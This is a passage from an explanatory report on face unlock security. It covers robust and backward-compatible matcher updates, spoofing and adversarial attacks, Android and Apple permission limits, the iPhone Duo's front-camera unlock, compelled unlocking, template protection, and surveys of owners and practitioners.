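The first term rewards the right answer. D measures how far the outputs of f, the model in training, are from another model's outputs on the same altered picture. The last term pulls f towards the old model only where the old model gave the right answer. The weights a and b set the balance. An attack chooses x′ to maximise the total, as in ordinary adversarial training.

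Angioni and colleagues tested RCAT on ten updates in which the new model was both more accurate and more robust. They compared it with simply installing the newer model and with two methods that also imitate the old model where it was right. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

| Update method | Errors on ordinary pictures | New errors on ordinary pictures | Attacks that succeed | Pictures newly vulnerable to attack |
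|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the newer model | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Imitate the old model on ordinary pictures | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Imitate it on altered pictures | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| RCAT | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

RCAT removed about a third of the new errors on ordinary pictures but hardly any of the new vulnerabilities. In three of the ten updates, it left slightly more pictures newly vulnerable than installing the newer model did. Its advantage is that it improved accuracy while losing little robustness. A manufacturer that compared the methods only on ordinary pictures would have chosen the second method, which had the fewest errors but the weakest resistance to attack.

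Angioni and colleagues did not test face matchers, but the mechanism is not specific to objects. Training minimises the average error, which does not guarantee a correct result for any particular picture.

### Why a new matcher cannot read old templates

Replacing a matcher can also make the phone reject its owner, because the phone still holds a template computed by the old matcher. Ordinary classifiers do not have this problem. Training controls the distances between face embeddings but not the direction of each one, so one matcher might put the owner at (1, 0, 0) and another at (0, 1, 0). Each can recognise the owner from its own template, but the squared distance between the two embeddings is 2, far above any sensible threshold.

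Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, trained an old face matcher on half the people in a collection of 59,000 celebrities and a new one on all of them. The new matcher recognised practically nobody from templates made by the old one.

Their solution, backward-compatible training, uses the old matcher's last layer, which assigned each embedding to a person during training. The trainers freeze that layer and add a second loss:

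total loss = loss with the new last layer + λ × loss with the old last layer

The second term penalises the new matcher if the old layer cannot recognise people from the new embeddings. This keeps the new embeddings close enough to the old ones for comparison, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the results on IJB-C at a FAR of 1 in 10,000.

| Matcher used on the new picture | Matcher that made the template | Genuine pairs accepted |
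|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.86% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0% |
| New, backward-compatible | Old | 80.25% |
| New, backward-compatible | Same new matcher | 85.36% |
| New, trained independently | Same new matcher | 86.96% |

With compatible training, owners would see a small improvement at once and a larger one after enrolling again. The acceptance rate would be 1.6 percentage points lower than with a matcher trained without the constraint. Compatibility can also fail when the type of loss function changes between versions. Shen and colleagues tried two such changes. After one, the new matcher did slightly better on old templates than the old matcher had, but after the other it accepted 67% of genuine pairs, down from 73%.

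Forcing a new model to align with the old one can also carry over old mistakes. If the old model could barely tell two classes apart, the new one may confuse them too, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning*. For faces, those classes might be two similar-looking brothers. Zhou and colleagues push such classes apart before aligning the new model. This improved results on pictures of landmarks and products, but they did not test faces.

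A different approach is to translate the embeddings. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same pictures through two matchers, calculated the rotation that best turned one set of embeddings into the other, and tested it on different people. With ArcFace and another matcher, AdaFace, the rotation raised acceptance of genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild from 0.8% to 96.7%. On a collection of frontal celebrity portraits, acceptance reached only 68.4%. These results are for a FAR of 1 in 100, much higher than a phone allows.

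Translating stored embeddings for a new model takes almost no work on a phone, which stores only a few, but a large operator has more to do. According to *PoTAS* (2026), one such method has to convert every stored embedding before the new model can be used for any query. A thief who steals old templates may also be able to translate them, so replacing the matcher does not make stolen templates useless.

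Recomputing the templates from the enrolment photos avoids these compromises, but it requires keeping the photos, and an iPhone discards them. *Privacy-Preserving Model Upgrades with Bidirectional Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) says that backward-compatible training brings limited gains over a series of upgrades, because the stored embeddings never improve. A phone could instead build a new template when the owner next enters the passcode, but it could mistakenly enrol a relative who knows the passcode.

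### Whether retraining ends an attack

Retraining on a newly discovered attack usually helps against that attack, but it may do little against the next one and can weaken protection against earlier ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found both effects in object classifiers. Models trained to resist small changes in brightness were much less resistant to other changes, such as slight distortions of shape. Further training on a new attack alone then made the models less resistant to the brightness changes.

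Dai and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising the model whenever an attack moved its outputs far from those for the original picture. This raised accuracy against the worst of three attacks by 5.48%, but some forgetting remained.

Liveness models forget in the same way. Li and colleagues warn that training only on new spoofs makes a model worse at detecting old ones, and that privacy law often prevents developers from keeping users' faces for retraining. A manufacturer can partly avoid this problem by recording spoofs of volunteers who agree to long-term storage. Frequent small updates may make forgetting worse. In a test of malware detectors over 48 monthly updates, *Retrofit* (2025) found that shorter update cycles with less new data interfered more with what the model had already learned.

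Earlier defences give little reason to expect a permanent fix. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Later researchers found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 worked mainly by hiding the information attackers normally use to search for such examples, and designed attacks that got around this. A third group broke 13 more defences published between 2018 and 2020. Each group adapted its attacks to the defence being tested, something the original tests had not done well enough.

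Adversarial training has held up better, but only against the kinds of input changes used in training. Retraining is still worthwhile if it makes a cheap, widely known attack fail, because the attacker then needs more skill or money.

### Checks before release

A manufacturer should measure FAR and FRR again at the new matcher's own threshold, separately by age, sex and skin tone. The test must use people who were not in the training data. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) found that overlap between the test and training sets inflates accuracy at low FARs by an order of magnitude. It checks for overlap by comparing each test person with about 2 million people in the training set. A match counts as suspicious only if it is closer than 99.9% of the best matches for people known to be absent from that set. The matcher used for this audit must not have been trained on the same set,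 or it would score the people in it too highly.

Averages for each group can still hide negative flips, where the new matcher refuses someone the old one accepted. Running both versions on the same captures shows how many people are affected and whether the refusals fall mainly on a few owners.

Testers should measure SAR again even if only the matcher has changed. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which matchers that were better at recognising genuine faces tended to accept more photos and videos of those faces. The test should cover each group of users and every type of spoof that earlier versions learned to stop. For adversarial examples, testers should replay the old altered pictures and then search for new ones against the new model, as Angioni and colleagues did.

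Finally, the manufacturer needs to be able to reverse the update. It can release the update to a small share of devices first and keep the old matcher and old template on each device until the new ones have proved reliable. Without the old template, restoring the old matcher would force every owner to enrol again.

The April 2025 Windows Hello update broke sign-in on some computers, and the temporary workaround was to set up the face or PIN again (Petri, *April 2025 Patch Tuesday Update Breaks Windows Hello Login*, 2025). Owners who missed unlocking in the dark had no clear way to reverse the change, according to BetaNews' *Windows Hello Facial Recognition Fails in the Dark After Update*. Reversing it would also have reopened the flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. When the old version has a known security hole, it is safer to turn face unlock off and use the PIN until a corrected update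 is ready.

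## Which data and actions a face unlock should protect, and which to keep off the device

Face unlock will sometimes open for the wrong person, however well the manufacturer trains its models. Owners and operators can limit the damage by choosing what that person can see and do. Face unlock should give access to very little if it is easy to fool, and can give access to more if it is hard to fool.

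The cost formula used for the match threshold can be adapted to this choice. Letting a face open something, instead of asking for a passcode each time, is worthwhile if

n × c > q × p × H

Here n is the number of times the owner opens the item in a year, and c is the inconvenience of typing a passcode once. The yearly chance that someone with a photo of the owner gets hold of the phone is q, the chance that the photo works is p, and the harm that follows if it does is H. So face unlock is good enough as long as H is no greater than n × c / (q × p).

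Suppose typing the passcode wastes three cents' worth of time and q is 2%. By the earlier calculation, an attacker with a spoof gets in within three tries about 20% of the time at the highest spoof acceptance rate in Android's Class 3 band, and 66% of the time at the highest rate in Class 1.

| Item | Times opened per year | Largest acceptable harm, p = 20% | Largest acceptable harm, p = 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
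| The phone itself | 7,300 | $55,000 | $17,000 |
| Password store | 200 | $1,500 | $450 |
| Scan of a passport | 4 | $30 | $9 |

A criminal with a passport scan can easily do more than $30 of harm, so the phone's owner should type a passcode on those four occasions even if the phone has a good liveness check. The harm in the first row has to include harm from everything an unlocked phone shows without a further check. That usually includes email, which an intruder can use to reset the passwords of other accounts.

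### What each Android class may open

Android gives a face unlock system more rights if it accepts fewer spoofs. The table lists the rights and limits for each class.

| Class | What a face may do | Longest time before the PIN, pattern or password |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Open the phone, confirm the owner to apps and release apps' keys | 72 hours |
| 2 | Open the phone and confirm the owner to apps | 24 hours, or 4 hours without use |
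| 1 | Open the phone | 24 hours, or 4 hours without use |

A banking app can encrypt its login details with a key that Keystore, Android's protected storage for cryptographic keys, will use only after a successful match. With a Class 2 face unlock, the app receives only the result of the match. An attacker who has tampered with the app could change a failed result to a successful one, but this would not decrypt anything encrypted with such a key.

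A stricter class also means entering the PIN less often. Someone who sleeps for more than four hours has to enter it every morning on a Class 1 or Class 2 phone, or 365 times a year. On a Class 3 phone, which has a 72-hour limit, they have to enter it about 122 times a year.

Android has become stricter about weak methods over time. Since Android 10, trust agents can keep an unlocked phone open for longer but can no longer unlock a locked one. They work under conditions the owner has chosen, such as a paired watch being nearby. Android 10 also deprecated Trusted Face, an older form of face unlock. Android calls Class 1 a temporary class that could go away.

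### Actions that always need the passcode on Apple devices

Face ID meets a high standard, but Apple still does not let it authorise everything. Apple always requires the passcode or password for:

- updating the software
- erasing the device
- viewing or changing the passcode settings
- installing configuration profiles, which can change many settings at once
- unlocking the privacy and security settings on a Mac

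Most of these actions could let an intruder who got in once by chance keep control of the device. For example, an intruder who changed the passcode would no longer need to get past face unlock. Owners seldom do any of these things, so the requirement inconveniences them little.

Besides applying the 48-hour limit described earlier, Apple requires the passcode when an iPhone's owner has not used it to unlock the phone for 156 hours and has not used their face for four. Somebody who types the passcode at 8 on Monday morning reaches 156 hours at 8 on Sunday evening. The phone keeps accepting their face that evening, then asks for the passcode after a night's sleep. Most owners therefore have to type it about once a week.

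Face unlock while wearing a mask has a shorter limit of 6.5 hours after the owner last unlocked the phone with their face, the passcode, an Apple Watch or a Vision Pro headset. Each further unlock restarts this period. A remote lock command also disables face unlock until someone enters the passcode.

### The iPhone Duo

The iPhone Duo, a folding phone released in October 2026, shows how a manufacturer can add a weaker face unlock without giving it all the permissions of a stronger one. Instead of Face ID, the phone has Touch ID in the side button, where it works whether the phone is open or closed (Apple, 2026). The depth camera that Face ID needs is hard to fit into such a thin phone, according to *The iPhone Duo Is Getting Face Unlock* (Wong, 2026).

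On 16 November 2026, Apple added a setting called "Unlock with Front Camera" to the second developer beta of iOS 27.3. To enrol, the owner looks at the camera and then turns their face up, down, left and right, as Snell describes in a post quoted by Tsai. The feature has several limits:

- It works only with the camera on the outer display, so an owner who has unfolded the phone needs Touch ID or the passcode.
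- It works only if the owner has recently used Touch ID or the passcode, and it lapses after 45 minutes of inactivity.
- It does not authorise Apple Pay, fill in passwords or open apps that the owner has locked.
- It struggles in a dark room, according to iMore's *iPhone Duo gets face unlock in iOS 27.3 beta* (2026), because it has no infrared camera.

Apple told Gizmodo that the front-camera feature is about as accurate as Touch ID, whose false match probability is 1 in 50,000, but lacks the protections of Touch ID and Face ID (Olma quotes the reply). Despite the similar accuracy, Apple lets users authorize payments with a fingerprint but not with the front camera. The difference presumably reflects how well each method resists deliberate attacks, but Apple has given no figure for that resistance.

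Reports disagree about whether a photo can fool the Duo. AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) says a photo can't trick the feature. The blogger's video mentioned earlier appears to show the opposite, but it is weak evidence because 快科技 did not name the blogger or give the number of tries. A few failed attempts would also be weak evidence that photos don't work. If a photo works 20% of the time, five independent attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). One genuine success would show that the SAR is above zero, but not how far above.

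Face unlock with ordinary cameras has a poor record against photos and videos. In *Apple's FaceID*, Schneier quotes an article describing how researchers fooled laptops with a printed photo in 2009, and how a journalist beat an Alibaba system in 2015 with a video of himself blinking. It is sensible to assume that a determined person with a photo might open a Duo, so Apple's limits make sense.

The time limit gives a thief much less time to get past face unlock. The next table shows how long face unlock keeps working after a theft if nobody unlocks the phone in the meantime.

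| System | Time available to the thief |
|---|---|
| Android Class 3 | Up to 72 hours, counted from the last PIN, pattern or password |
| Android Classes 1 and 2 | Up to 4 hours |
| Face ID | Up to 48 hours, or 4 if the owner has not typed the passcode for 156 hours |
| Face ID with a mask | Up to 6.5 hours |
| iPhone Duo front camera | Up to 45 minutes |

The Duo's time limit would stop a thief who needed ten hours to identify the owner, find a photo and make a mask. It does much less against a colleague who already has a photo and takes the phone from a desk. That colleague could not pay with Apple Pay, but could read messages and open the email app unless the owner had locked it.

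On 7 December, Apple gave developers a release candidate, normally the last test version, that still included the front-camera unlock (Caruana, 2026, *Apple seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 release candidates*). Apple had not yet announced a public release date.

Having two kinds of face unlock may confuse people. Olma objects that a glance now means different things on different iPhones, after Apple spent years teaching customers that it is secure. An editor at iMore was also concerned that owners would assume the two kinds are equally secure because they feel similar to use. Owners may learn the difference when they try to pay with a glance and the phone refuses.

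Third-party software may not have such limits. Tsai mentions FaceUnlock, a $1 app for Macs that types the owner's password into the lock screen when it recognises them on the camera. The app must therefore be able to retrieve the password. A recognised face then unlocks everything the password unlocks at login, even if the camera is easy to fool.

### What Pixel phones allow

Google's Pixels also rely on an ordinary camera, but their face unlock can authorise purchases and log the owner in to apps. They are the only major Android phones that allow this, according to *Apple brings camera-based Face ID to iPhone Duo* (Simons, 2026). The others use camera-based face unlock only for the lock screen, as Apple does on the Duo.

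The difference fits Android's rules, since recent Pixels meet the Class 3 standard. Pixel owners get more convenience than Duo owners, but a successful spoof also exposes more. If a photo works 5% of the time on both phones, a person with three tries has a 14% chance of unlocking either one. On either phone, that person can then read whatever is not locked separately. On the Pixel, they may also be able to buy things and enter a banking app, because a photo that worked once will often work again.

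Simons advises security-conscious people to avoid face unlock on the Duo and most other Android phones. A less strict option is to use face unlock for the lock screen and a fingerprint for apps that hold money or passwords, if the app allows it.

### Sorting data by the harm a stranger could do

When deciding how to protect something, it helps to consider how often the owner needs it and whether anyone can undo the harm if someone misuses it. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment, but no one can undo a blackmailer seeing a private photo.

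| Data | What a stranger could do with it | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Email and text messages | Reset passwords and receive login codes | On the phone, with the app locked separately |
| Password store | Sign in to most of the owner's accounts | On the phone, behind a fingerprint, a strong face unlock or its own password |
| Recovery codes | Get past two-step login and shut the owner out | On paper, away from the phone |
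| Payment and banking apps | Spend or transfer money | On the phone, with a separate PIN and a low transfer limit |
| Identity documents | Open accounts in the owner's name | In a wallet app that asks for authentication, with no scans among the photos |
| Health records | Expose a diagnosis or a pregnancy | In a locked app, with downloaded copies deleted |
| Intimate images | Blackmail the owner or publish them | Off the phone, or in a folder with its own passcode |
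| An employer's files | Expose customers or trade secrets | In a work profile that the employer can erase |
| Names of a journalist's sources | Put other people in danger | Off the phone |

**Passwords and recovery codes.** A password store is valuable to a thief, but removing it from the phone can make accounts less secure if the owner then reuses one simple password everywhere. Recovery codes are easier to keep off the phone because people need them perhaps once in several years. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* describe saved recovery codes as something to print or write down and keep offline. If a screenshot of the codes is on the same phone as the password store, a thief who unlocks the phone could get both.

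**Payments.** European rules require banks to check two independent things for most online payments, chosen from something the customer knows, has or is. A phone and a face can meet this requirement, but a thief who has stolen the phone then only has to get past the face check. A banking-app PIN that differs from the phone's passcode adds something the thief does not have.

A digital driving licence in a wallet app can reveal only what a shop needs, such as whether the customer is over 18, while a photo of the licence reveals everything on it and a thief can copy it in seconds. Owners often forget they still have such a photo after sending it to a landlord or a hotel.

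**Health records.** The US Department of Health and Human Services said in 2022 guidance that the federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, generally do not protect information that people keep on their own phones. It advises clinicians who use mobile devices to protect them with a password or other authentication, encryption, and remote erasure.

**Work files.** NIST's guidelines for managing mobile devices recommend tools that let an employer separate work data from personal data and erase it remotely. Remote erasure works only once the phone connects to a network, so the most sensitive files are safer on a server that requires a separate login. Convenience is a poor reason for a journalist to keep a source's name on a phone, because the harm would fall on the source, who never agreed to the risk.

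Data is "off the phone" only if the phone cannot open it. Moving photos to a cloud folder adds little protection if the phone stays signed in to that folder.

### When a separate app lock helps

iPhones have let owners lock individual apps since iOS 18, and Android 15 introduced a private space, a separate area for apps that can have its own PIN. These locks are useful if somebody snatches a phone while it is open, or if the owner hands it to a friend to look at a picture.

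App locks help less against a spoof if they check the same face as the lock screen. Both checks use the same camera and matcher, so a photo that has just opened the phone will probably open the app too. If a photo fools the phone 20% of the time, it could pass both checks close to 20% of the time, compared with 4% if the checks were independent. With a fingerprint or a separate PIN, the intruder has to get past a different kind of check. Apple requires Touch ID for locked apps on the Duo.

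### A thief who knows the passcode

Most of these protections fail if the thief has watched the owner type the passcode, because the passcode normally works wherever a face does. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported on thieves who watched iPhone owners type their passcodes in bars, then stole the phones, changed the owners' Apple account passwords and emptied their bank accounts.

Apple responded in January 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, it changes the rules in two ways:

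1. Some actions, including using saved passwords and erasing the phone, require Face ID or Touch ID, and the passcode no longer works as a fallback.
2. More damaging actions, such as changing the passcode, the Apple account password or the enrolled face, require a successful match, an hour's wait and then another match.

The one-hour delay gives the owner time to notice the theft and mark the phone as lost. But owners whose face the phone fails to recognize cannot use the passcode for these actions until they reach a familiar place. Someone who wants to change their passcode while travelling also has to wait.

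Stolen Device Protection does not stop a thief with the passcode from opening the phone and reading apps that have no lock of their own, which is another reason to give a banking app its own PIN. By default, it also does nothing at home, where a relative or partner is the likelier intruder, but owners can apply the extra checks everywhere. Outside trusted places, Google's similar feature, Identity Check, requires a biometric to change important settings.

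Unlike ordinary face unlock, these features don't accept a passcode in place of a face, so errors in face recognition matter more. An identical twin who knows the passcode might pass both the face and passcode checks.

### Compelled unlocking

Police or border officers may want to open a phone against its owner's wishes. Face unlock is easier for them to get past than a passcode, because they can hold the phone up to the owner's face without the owner's help. The attention check makes this harder if the owner looks away or closes their eyes.

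In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but courts disagree about whether unlocking a phone counts as testimony. In April 2024, a federal appeals court in California ruled in *United States v. Payne* that police could force a parolee's thumb onto his phone, because this required no thought from him. In January 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown*, reasoning that a suspect who unlocked a phone with his thumb on an agent's orders had revealed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it. Both cases involved thumbs, but similar arguments would apply to faces.

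A passcode has stronger legal protection in some states because disclosing it reveals something the person knows. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Utah have sided with suspects who refused to give theirs, but those of Massachusetts and New Jersey have allowed judges to order suspects to unlock their devices if prosecutors meet certain conditions.

Elsewhere, the distinction may matter little. In the United Kingdom, a law from 2000 lets authorities with the right permission order somebody to hand over a passcode. Refusal can bring up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in March 2025 that police could press a suspect's finger onto a phone if a judge had approved the search and the intrusion was proportionate.

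If police seize an iPhone on Friday afternoon and nobody unlocks it, Face ID stops working by Sunday afternoon, so a judge's permission on Monday to use the owner's face comes too late. An owner who expects trouble can suspend face unlock with the buttons described earlier, or switch the phone off. Switching it off gives stronger protection, because after a restart most of the phone's data stays encrypted until somebody enters the passcode. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, advises protesters to turn off face and fingerprint unlock before they set out.

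### Why face data is itself sensitive

A face unlock system also creates new data that somebody could steal. Owners can change a leaked password, but they cannot change their face.

Phones reduce this risk by keeping the encrypted template on the device. According to Apple, the iPhone's Secure Enclave also compares the face with the template and sends the rest of the phone only the result.

A network can learn to turn embeddings back into faces. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*. They ran many faces through a matcher to get their embeddings, then trained a second network to draw each face from its embedding. They did not need the matcher's weights. At a FAR of 1 in 1,000, the matcher accepted 95% of the reconstructed faces when it compared them with the photo that produced the stolen embedding, and 58% when it compared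 them with another photo of the same person, which is closer to a real attack.

A phone's liveness check could still stop a reconstructed face, just as it could stop the synthetic faces described earlier. Apple's Touch ID guards against this kind of reconstruction by discarding the fine fingerprint details that a copy would need, but a face embedding has no such safeguard unless its designer adds one.

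Face templates need protection against tampering as well as theft, because an attacker who can change them does not need to reconstruct a face from them. In 2025, security researchers showed that somebody with administrator rights on certain Windows computers could alter the stored face data so that their own face signed in to another user's account. Microsoft offers more isolated storage that prevents this, but it needs hardware that some computers lack.

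An operator can make stolen templates less useful by scrambling them with a secret rotation R before storing them. Rotating two embeddings in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged:

‖R f(x₁) − R f(x₂)‖² = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

In the three-number example, the owner's template was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a new capture was (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose the secret is to move the first number to the end. The operator stores the shifted template, (0.8, 0, 0.6), and compares it with the shifted capture, (0.6, 0, 0.8). The squared distance is still 0.08, so the owner gets in. A thief who drew a face from the stored numbers without undoing the shift would aim at a point whose squared distance from the owner's real template is 1.04, and a system with a threshold of 0.7 would refuse it.

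After a leak, the operator can choose a new rotation, much as a customer chooses a new password. The protection disappears if the thief also steals the rotation, R. A thief can calculate R from the plain and scrambled embeddings of enough people, much as Rubab and colleagues calculated the rotation between two matchers. Giving each customer a different rotation makes this calculation much harder.

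### Keeping or deleting the enrolment photos

Operators also have to decide whether to keep the photos they used to compute the templates. This choice affects how easily they can replace the matcher later.

| What the operator stores | When it replaces the matcher | If a thief steals and reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment photos | It computes new templates from the photos | The thief has clear pictures for spoofs, and no later change of matcher helps |
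| Plain templates only | It translates them, with some loss of accuracy, or asks customers to enrol again | The thief can try to reconstruct faces |
| Scrambled templates only | The same, after undoing the rotation | The thief also needs the secret rotation |
| Templates on each customer's own device | Customers may have to enrol again | The thief has to attack the devices one at a time |

Suppose a bank has a million customers and replaces its matcher every two years. If it keeps their enrolment photos, it can avoid asking them to enrol again, which would cost $2 per customer in support calls and abandoned accounts. A leak of the photos would cause $100 of harm per customer. Keeping the photos saves $2 million but puts $100 million at risk, so it pays only if the chance of a leak over those two years is below 2%. The harm to customers would also last well beyond the period the bank counts.

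Many people already have photos of their face online, which reduces the extra harm from leaked enrolment photos. But enrolment photos are usually sharper and taken straight on, and an operator's database links each one to a name and an account. A leak of infrared or depth images would be worse, since they could help an attacker build spoofs for cameras that an ordinary photo does not fool.

The law may limit which data an operator can keep. European data protection law treats biometric data used to identify a person as a special category that needs extra justification. Illinois requires companies that hold scans of face geometry to destroy them once they have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. An operator that still wants to keep photos to use with a future matcher can encrypt them, store them offline and keep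 the key separately. Changing the matcher then takes longer, but someone who breaks into the live service does not get the photos.

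## How owners and operators choose

Phone owners decide whether to use face unlock, and operators decide how much to spend protecting their models from attack. Researchers have studied both groups, mostly with small surveys and interviews, and have learned more about why people adopt a technology than about what people would give up to make it safer.

### Why owners turn face unlock on or off

Android phones gained face unlock at the end of 2011, and the iPhone gained a fingerprint reader two years later. In one of the first studies of both, Bhagavatula, Ur and colleagues asked ten people to unlock a Samsung Galaxy S4 by face and an iPhone 5s by fingerprint in five everyday situations (*Biometric Authentication on iPhone and Android*, USEC workshop on usable security, 2015). People found both methods easy in most of these situations, but nobody could unlock the Samsung by face in a dark room.

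The researchers also surveyed 198 phone owners online. They reopened the survey and advertised for people who had used face unlock because so few of the first Android respondents had. Respondents who had stopped using face unlock most often blamed unreliability. Of the iPhone owners, 61 used the fingerprint reader, 16 had stopped and 12 had never tried it. Forty of the 61 users named convenience as its biggest advantage.

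Face unlock has since become much more common. Mecke, Saad and colleagues ran the same survey with different people in December 2019 and January 2023 (*Do They Understand What They Are Using?*, 2024). None of the 57 respondents in 2019 mainly used their face to unlock their phone, but 12 of the 47 in 2023 did. Most respondents were students, so the figures don't describe phone owners in general. In a newer survey, *Unlocking with the Heart* (2026), 153 of 298 people who used biometrics used face recognition, about half of them alongside fingerprints.

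People may use face recognition more without rating it highly. In *Multimodal User Authentication in Smart Environments* (2023), respondents considered it about as easy and as secure as typing a password, and rated fingerprints higher than either. In a survey by Mecke and colleagues, people who used biometrics liked the speed, and one liked not having to type a PIN where others could see it. Those who avoided biometrics mentioned privacy, recognition errors and the difficulty of recovering from a leak, and one called face recognition "creepy and insecure".

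Some of these worries rest on a misunderstanding. In *It's Stored, Hopefully, on an Encrypted Server*, Lassak, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021) studied people who signed in to a website with their phone's fingerprint or face check. The phone does the comparison itself, but 67% of participants thought it sent their biometric data to the website. Biometric Update's *Biometrics adoption, inclusion gains depend on bridging the understanding gap* describes interviews with 22 older adults in China who were deciding whether to pay with their face. Concerns about data also put some of them off, and some feared losing control over payments.

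Knowing more about security does not necessarily make people avoid biometrics. For *Pretty Close to a Must-Have*, Wolf, Kuber and Aviv (2019) interviewed 19 security experts and 19 other phone users. The experts adopted biometrics more readily than the other users but trusted them less for sensitive transactions.

### What owners know about attacks and passcodes

Few participants in the 2015 study knew that a photograph could fool face unlock or that a mould could fool a fingerprint reader. Mecke and colleagues found more awareness. Among their respondents, 56% in 2019 and 64% in 2023 thought someone else could get into a device protected by a face, fingerprint or similar feature. When asked how they would attack a biometric system, 36 people in each round described some kind of imitation or replay, though fewer might have thought of spoofs unprompted.

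Surprisingly few mentioned attacking the fallback. Bhagavatula and colleagues had already pointed out that a biometric cannot be more secure than a PIN that always works in its place, although most users believed biometrics were more secure. This is true against a thief who guesses the PIN. But face unlock can still make a phone safer in a crowded bar, because the owner types the PIN less often and onlookers have fewer chances to see it.

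Biometrics could also improve the fallback passcode, because somebody who types it once a week can tolerate a much longer one than somebody who types it a hundred times a day. *On the Impact of Touch ID on iPhone Passcodes* (Cherapau, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people took advantage of this and found that owners mostly kept four-digit PINs whether or not they had Touch ID. According to *Touch ID*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, LERSSE, more than 30% did not know that an iPhone would accept a longer password, and only 12% correctly estimated how secure their passcode was. The study covered fingerprints, so it is indirect evidence about face unlock.

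### The pull of defaults

An owner who has never heard of an option will keep whatever the manufacturer chose. In 2015, Apple made six digits the default length for new iPhone passcodes. Owners could still choose four, but those who followed the instructions got a code with a million possible combinations instead of 10,000.

Face unlock defaults have sometimes favoured convenience over security. Tom's Guide's *See Which Phones Can Be Unlocked by Photos*, about an early Dutch consumer test, reports that a few Android phones resisted a photo only after the owner had turned up a face unlock setting, so owners who kept the default had weaker protection. Apple's attention check, by contrast, is on unless the owner turns it off.

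Manufacturers can also warn owners without changing the default. Speight found that some now give clearer warnings during setup, and Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports that Samsung tells owners its face recognition is a convenience rather than a high-security feature. A warning helps only if the owner reads it and has a better option. None of these studies measured how many owners change a face unlock setting after seeing a warning.

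### Whether people would give up accuracy for resistance to attack

A more robust matcher would probably reject its owner more often. The closest evidence on whether people would accept this comes from *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated systems that help decide mortgages, job applications, insurance premiums and prison sentences. Each participant considered one of these four uses, and some had to choose between accurate results and resistance to manipulation.

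| Use of the system | Chose an option favouring accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mortgage | 74% |
| Job application | 72% |
| Medical insurance | 68% |
| Prison sentence | 60% |

One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the percentages and the participants' comments agree. One participant argued that protecting a system from manipulation is pointless if its results are highly inaccurate.

These answers do not carry over easily to face unlock. In the survey, the manipulator was often an employee tampering with a decision about somebody else, whereas a phone thief harms the owner directly. A phone owner who is wrongly refused can also enter a passcode, while a rejected mortgage applicant has no such quick remedy. The survey's options described losses only in broad terms such as "slightly" or "highly" incorrect, so they cannot show whether people would accept, say, one extra refusal a day.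 Nobody has yet measured that preference among phone owners.

### What practitioners have seen and what they fear

People who build machine-learning systems have reported few attacks on their models. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described an attack on the model itself. The other descriptions were too vague to classify or concerned data breaches and ordinary hacking. Three of the five attacks on models involved misleading inputs. Two of those three concerned self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anybody had acted on purpose.

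Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. The next table counts the concerns they raised; one person could raise several.

| Concern | Times raised |
|---|---|
| Leaks, security or sharing of data | 52 |
| Ordinary security, such as access control | 35 |
| Attacks on machine-learning models | 21 |
| Communicating risk, protecting intellectual property and other organisational problems | 20 |
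| Privacy | 16 |
| Model problems without an attacker, such as changing data | 10 |

Only three answers in the survey mentioned adversarial examples. Organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced a circumvention, expected one or had used AI for longer. But the list of measures included documentation and incident plans, so an organisation with many measures had not necessarily trained a robust model. Only 5% of respondents worked in finance or insurance, so the survey is weak evidence about banks' experience.

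Smaller, newer studies have similar findings. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). Five had found security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, and about two thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. People with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference. A team of only machine-learning engineers may therefore overlook such attacks.

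Some of the 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) thought security was falling behind the technology. Three said their existing measures covered at least part of their systems' robustness. Others could not assure clients that their AI was secure because they could not check their vendors' security. A bank that buys face comparison as a service has the same difficulty.

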